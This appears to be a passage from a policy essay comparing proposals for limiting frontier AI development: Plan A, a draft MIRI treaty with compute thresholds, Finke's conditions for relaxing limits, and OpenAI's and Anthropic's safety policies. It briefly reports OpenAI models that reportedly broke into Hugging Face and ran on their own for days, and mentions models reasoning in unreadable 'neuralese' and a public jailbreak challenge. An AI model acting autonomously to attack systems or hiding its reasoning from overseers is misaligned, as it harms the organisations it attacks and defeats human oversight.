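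*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive, but there doesn't seem to be a detailed published answer to his three doubts. The nearest thing is the paper's reply to Krier, who has worked for the British government and expects the plan to turn the race into a more dangerous one between states. The paper argues that countries would be better able to manage a race because they would already have the means to slow down and coordinate. That may be right while the deal works, but Davidson worries about what happens when it stops working.

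### Fixed chips, better software

Davidson would reverse the plan. Governments would ban new chip factories and additional compute, and capabilities would rise slowly through better software. A cheater would then have far less unused power, so a breach would be slower and gain less before the others could respond.

The main drawback is reduced safety. Developers with plenty of compute can use very large models that reason in readable text, but those with less may have to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. Davidson concedes that this is a serious problem, but he thinks people will have to learn to align such systems eventually. Better software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. He would respond with stronger security and with algorithms that work well only at a very large scale or on the specialized chips of legitimate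 projects.

He leans toward starting with software because it keeps more options open. If governments find that they can't trust the new systems, they can add chips later. If they start with chips and then find that they can't detect or punish a breach, they would have to destroy hugely valuable data centers and factories to reverse the decision. But any algorithms discovered in the meantime would remain known, so adding chips later would combine better software with more hardware and make a breakdown dangerous again.

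Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and Plan A doesn't seem to settle the question either. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposed a similar "Plan A*", which restricts chip supply and lets algorithms advance, and expected it to gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Someone replied that it was among about five plans that can compete with the published one. But the reader who trusted mainly in verification thought Davidson's alternative was meaningfully worse than Plan A.

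One commenter suggested a more drastic step, destroying many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that equip them. The commenter expected that if the deal then failed, nobody could build leading systems again for 10 to 20 years. The project replied that this approach was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. Its main doubt was about hidden chips, which would matter more once the rest had been destroyed.

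The same commenter questioned whether regulators could control algorithms. The commenter imagined a 200-person American agency trying to work out whether an Indian company's vague paper conceals a forbidden advance. By the time the agency reaches the Indian regulators, other companies have probably copied the method. Inspectors can count chips and factories, but the commenter didn't think regulating algorithms could slow progress by more than half. If so, some developers would get past Plan A's ceiling, and software would advance faster than Davidson prefers. Restricting chips might still slow the search for better algorithms, because developers need chips to test them.

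A sudden discovery could upset any of these plans. A commenter defending Plan A on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thought the historical rate of such discoveries looked low, at least for designs that need much less compute than the leading systems. That is somewhat reassuring, but a decade is a long time to rely on the rate staying low.

### A narrower American lead

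Plan A would also remove most of the American lead. China would catch up on algorithms through published research and nearly catch up in compute. If the deal then broke down and neither side destroyed anything, Davidson thinks China could well win the race because of its industrial strength, and he fears a single global dictator. Even after mutual destruction, China would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. He doesn't consider this objection decisive, because he thinks the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises this one. But he would like versions that better preserve the present balance.

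China would be less willing to accept such a version. Alexander expects China to sign partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Japan left the naval treaties when it could get only a fixed share of a larger total. Letting China catch up avoids that problem, but in Gan's model a pause between equals fails sooner than one between a leader and a follower.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China expects to lose. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. If China is confident, it may see no need for one of the most invasive agreements in history. A Plan A author conceded that such confidence would undermine the argument that China would want a deal, but replied that it would give the United States more reason to want one, since the side falling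 behind generally has more to gain.

That answer works if one country knows it is falling behind. It doesn't cover the case where the United States expects to stay ahead and China expects to catch up, which is close to how Chris McGuire described the relationship in 2026.

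## Written rules for changing AI limits: proposed treaties and company policies

Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes about when its moving ceiling should rise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out, article by article, a procedure for changing limits under a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would set its limit below the level of the leading systems of 2025 and keep it there for decades if necessary, rather than allow a shared advance.

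### A limit that has to fall to stay in place

The draft treaty limits how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, a developer may use to train a system:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ operations | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned |
| Above $10^{23}$, to train an already existing model further | Banned |

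Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times the permitted maximum computation. Between 50 and 100 existing models had also exceeded the limit, and people could keep using them. Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000, would have to sit in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at full speed would need about two years to reach the banned level, so cheating with a small unmonitored cluster would be slow.

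A fixed number of operations does not fix a level of capability, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, the limit would drift like this:

| Years after signing | What $10^{24}$ operations achieve, in operations at signing | Limit that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
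| 0 | $1 \times 10^{24}$ | $1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 1 | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 2 | $9 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 4 | $81 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ |

After a little more than four years, the ban would have to start at a level where the draft now requires no approval. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, and inspectors would let medium-sized training runs use only methods on an approved list. Another worry is that a single discovery could suddenly make training much more efficient. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

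A technical body would test the models that developers train within the limits and propose changes to the limits. The body's director could change a limit immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could veto any change. Scher and colleagues value this veto because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

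But the veto can also block cuts to the limits. If algorithmic progress gets past the research ban and the director cuts the training limit to compensate, a country that benefits from the new methods can let the cut expire. The limit in the treaty then stays the same while the systems it permits become more capable, which is a loosening that nobody planned. Inspections of suspicious sites have a similar problem, because the draft requires the consent of both countries, including the one under suspicion. The draft relies on each country's own intelligence services to fill this gap.

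The treaty does allow one deliberate kind of loosening. Its technical body may exempt particular activities, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, from the training limit, and either country can veto an exemption. In the incentive constraint, these exemptions would raise the value of continued cooperation without bringing general systems closer to the threshold.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that its restrictions could end once alignment researchers have a track record of success lasting years, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. A closely monitored global project would then take over AI development. The 2026 conference version of their paper also cites a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for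 a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in".

### Why advancing at all may be the danger

Scher and colleagues argue against advancing now and pausing later. Nobody can reliably predict at what scale of training a dangerous capability will appear, so parties that plan to stop just short of it may overshoot. Once a dangerous system exists, inspectors also have to control who runs it, which is much more invasive than controlling who trains the next one. And if the system can do AI research, it can find algorithms that make up for limits on hardware.

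This is the strongest case against a planned loosening, because it applies even if the loosening works as cartel theory predicts. Two countries could advance together, keep every promise and still build something they can't control. The advance could also weaken the agreement. In Gan's model, an agreement never formed if monitoring cost twice as much, and a system that is dangerous to run could easily double that cost.

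The argument also applies to Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts, which is supposed to give AI systems time to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems could solve the problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them would add to the risk that the research is supposed to remove. The early systems might also be misaligned.

The draft treaty discourages cheating by making it less likely to succeed, whereas a cartel reduces what a cheater can gain. Scher and colleagues consider a race to superintelligence a loss for everyone and call the incentive to cheat illusory, much as Katzke and Futerman do. They recognize that some governments will disagree, so the treaty authorizes cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes against a country that is building superintelligence. The other parties agree in advance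 not to treat such action as aggression.

That requires enough time to act, and Scher and colleagues concede that a country might be able to break out quickly because the treaty lets existing chips remain in use. A country without chips and chip factories might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They keep the chips so that people don't lose the benefits of current AI, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce the treaty to compensate for the shorter breakout time. In Gan's model, accumulating compute weakened the pause, which gives reason to doubt that these would be enough.

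They also foresee that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. The only option in between would be to change the limits jointly, which the two governments would have to negotiate under pressure.

### Conditions for raising a limit

Finke starts from a similar limit on training compute but expects it to rise in steps. A relaxation condition, written into the agreement, determines when the next step comes. Finke judges such conditions by four criteria:

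- Accuracy means that the condition captures whether the risk has really fallen, even if people try to manipulate it.
- Verifiability means that all parties can tell when someone has met it.
- Preservation of sovereignty means that a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI.
- Precedent means that similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Accuracy matters most to Finke, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The grades are qualitative:

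| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
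| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Some of these grades look generous. An absence of incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, although Finke concedes that good behavior under the limit may reveal little about more capable systems above it. It also gets a high grade for verifiability, although investigators may be unable to tell whether an AI system or its user caused the harm, and a party that wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident.

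Progress in preparedness, in both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets the highest grade for accuracy, but only if someone can measure it. Finke describes a test in which outsiders spent 3,000 hours trying to extract harmful answers from a protected AI system. Nobody succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If an agreement had used the first test as the condition for relaxing its limit, it would have raised the limit based on evidence that soon proved inadequate.

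A council of experts could make a broader judgment, but governments may not want to hand over the decision, because they might weigh unemployment against extinction differently or be more or less cautious than the council. Companies would also work hard to meet any condition they stood to profit from, whatever its purpose. The trade rules had the same problem with false claims of need, but claimants there usually had to prove harm, whereas an AI developer would have to prove safety.

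### Falling risk and rising temptation

Finke's conditions raise the limit when the risk has fallen. A cartel loosens its terms when the temptation to cheat has risen, whatever has happened to risk. The two rules agree only some of the time:

| | Cheating has become more tempting | Cheating has not become more tempting |
|---|---|---|
| Risk has fallen enough | Both rules loosen the limit | Only Finke's rule does |
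| Risk is still too high | Only the cartel rule does | Neither does |

The lower-left case describes the two-country example at its capability threshold, if nobody has yet made the next systems safe. The cartel rule then favors letting both countries advance together, to keep them in the agreement. Finke's rule keeps the limit where it is, even though this makes cheating more likely. In the upper-right case, better defenses might reduce both the danger of advanced AI and the value of a lead. The agreement would not be at risk, and the parties would raise the limit only because they wanted better systems.

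Partial success in safety research can push an agreement into the lower-left case. If a race becomes somewhat safer, a country has less to fear from one, and a successful breakout is worth more because the cheater is likelier to survive it. The figures below come from changing the inputs to Gan's main example so that safety research removes the same share of the risk from every outcome:

| Share of the risk removed | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Critical window (months) | Last month the agreement holds |
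|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| A quarter | 30% | 11.1 | about 3 |
| Half | 20% | 17.8 | never |

With half the risk gone, a race still has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe, so no sensible council would approve a higher limit. But each country now gains only 1.05 by cooperating instead of racing, down from 1.5, and a successful breakout yields 3.7 instead of 3.2. No monitoring that the countries would pay for can deter a breakout. Safety research can therefore weaken the incentive to comply well before it makes compliance unnecessary. The exact figures depend on Gan's illustrative inputs, but this general result doesn't depend on them much.

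Conditions for relaxing limits based on risk therefore can't be expected to hold an agreement together as well. When there are signs that the temptation to cheat is rising, a treaty could require more inspections or give the country most likely to cheat a larger share of the benefits, while changing the limit itself only on evidence about safety. This would be consistent with Scher and colleagues' argument, provided the parties could afford the extra inspections.

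### Five years, and then a decision

Finke recommends a compromise for an agreement between the NATO countries and China. The limit would stay in force for five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties can't agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

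The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research before they knew what to restrict. They agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for that order, so the limits would come first and the conditions for lifting them later. The advantage is that the drafters would see how safety research fares under the limits before deciding what it must achieve for them to be lifted.

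However, a fixed term weakens the agreement as its end approaches. In an ordinary year of the two-country example, cheating gained 8 and cooperation was worth 16. In the last year of a fixed term, cooperation is worth 16 only if the parties renew, so it matches the gain from cheating only if both think renewal is at least 50 percent likely. This threshold assumes that renewal is permanent. If each renewal lasts two years and is equally uncertain, the threshold rises to about 74 percent. A party that wants to end the limit could also withhold its consent until the term runs out. Making the limit continue unless all parties agree to change it would remove that option, but the parties would give up some sovereignty.

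The earlier treaties offer little guidance on ending an AI limit because it has succeeded. Finke surveyed arms and environmental agreements and found none that specify when the whole treaty becomes void because it has met its goal. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied party may leave:

| Agreement | Notice a party must give | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
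| Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after the first four years | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months, and surrender of chips | |

Past treaties do not show that long notice periods keep members from leaving. For instance, nuclear-armed states never joined the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, so its members had little to gain by leaving. When a government did want a restricted technology, withdrawal clauses let it leave easily. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defenses against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other countries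 still dispute whether its withdrawal was lawful.

Finke includes a withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and would leave it out if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The four-month notice period is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken, so the parties would have time to respond to an outsider's new facility. But a party could also start building its own data center on the day it gave notice and have it ready when the limit lifted.

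Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a country would gain almost nothing by leaving. During its year of notice, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the remaining parties would still be allowed to attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would make it hard for a country to simply withdraw and then race, but they may be too harsh. In Rosendorff and Milner's trade model, governments prefer to cheat when the penalty for using a legal exception is too high. Similarly, a country determined to build superintelligence would be more likely to keep its chips and start in secret than to give notice and lose them.

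### When companies adjust their own limits

Finke hopes AI companies will develop their existing conditions for releasing a model into conditions for relaxing a treaty's limits. The existing conditions are in company safety policies, which are unilateral promises. A company can rewrite its policy without anyone else's consent, and no rival gives up anything in return.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level without sufficient safeguards. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. The policy therefore sets the conditions for lifting its own limits, and OpenAI's leadership decides when the company has met them.

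The framework also covers the case where another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote when it introduced the policy that "we may adjust our requirements" if this happens, because such a release raises the danger for everyone and OpenAI's own safeguards can then do less to reduce it. Before adjusting, OpenAI has to confirm the rival's conduct, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

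This reasoning is partly right about misuse, because a terrorist who can already use one unprotected system gains little from a second. The reasoning is much weaker for systems that might act against their developers' wishes, because each one adds a separate danger, however carelessly another company has behaved. If two such systems each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is almost 10 percent.

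The promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents standards from collapsing completely. Two companies with the same clause can't keep undercutting each other, since they can't both be the more protective one. But if a third company has no such clause, the other two could lower their protections to just above its level. Each new, less careful competitor would lower that level further.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when they judge whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may therefore never need the special clause and its public notice.

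Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after its publication. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as clearly better than the old one but says it "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how certain OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. This also affects the rival clause, because people outside the company can't tell how far a requirement has moved if nobody knows how strong it was originally.

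A dispute in 2026 showed that the effect of written rules depends heavily on who interprets them. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model at the High level for cybersecurity, and outside experts said the company had omitted required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, according to Fortune (2026). The wording of OpenAI's framework supports either reading, because such autonomy appears in the description of the risk but not in the list of required safeguards. In July, OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet even OpenAI's condition for requiring the safeguards.

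In the spring of 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach, the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching the Critical level (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and still applied the 2025 version. OpenAI had originally expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but no finished rewrite seems to have appeared by then or since.

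In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No company has a significant lead in a close race, so the promise to pause would lapse when competitive pressure is strongest.

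A serious argument for doing this is that a company that stops alone loses its position while its competitors build much the same system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But this is an argument for a joint agreement, and a unilateral revision doesn't create one, because it doesn't require any competitor to inspect its own systems, slow down or consult Anthropic.

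Companies sometimes restrain themselves without an agreement. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20 percent extra compute. By November, OpenAI had paused training again and held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). These were real sacrifices, but OpenAI had its own reasons to make them after its systems attacked another company. Anthropic did not match the August pause. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

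OpenAI's rival clause could preserve some restraint if a single competitor behaved carelessly, because it limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards and requires it to announce the change. The clause might also discourage carelessness slightly, since a competitor that skipped safeguards to get ahead would see OpenAI relax its own. But OpenAI promises to remain the more careful of the two, so the competitor would keep part of its advantage. Anthropic's revision does less to encourage restraint, because it mostly records that the company no longer considered a pause worth promising without a comfortable lead, and it gives no other company a reason to hold back.
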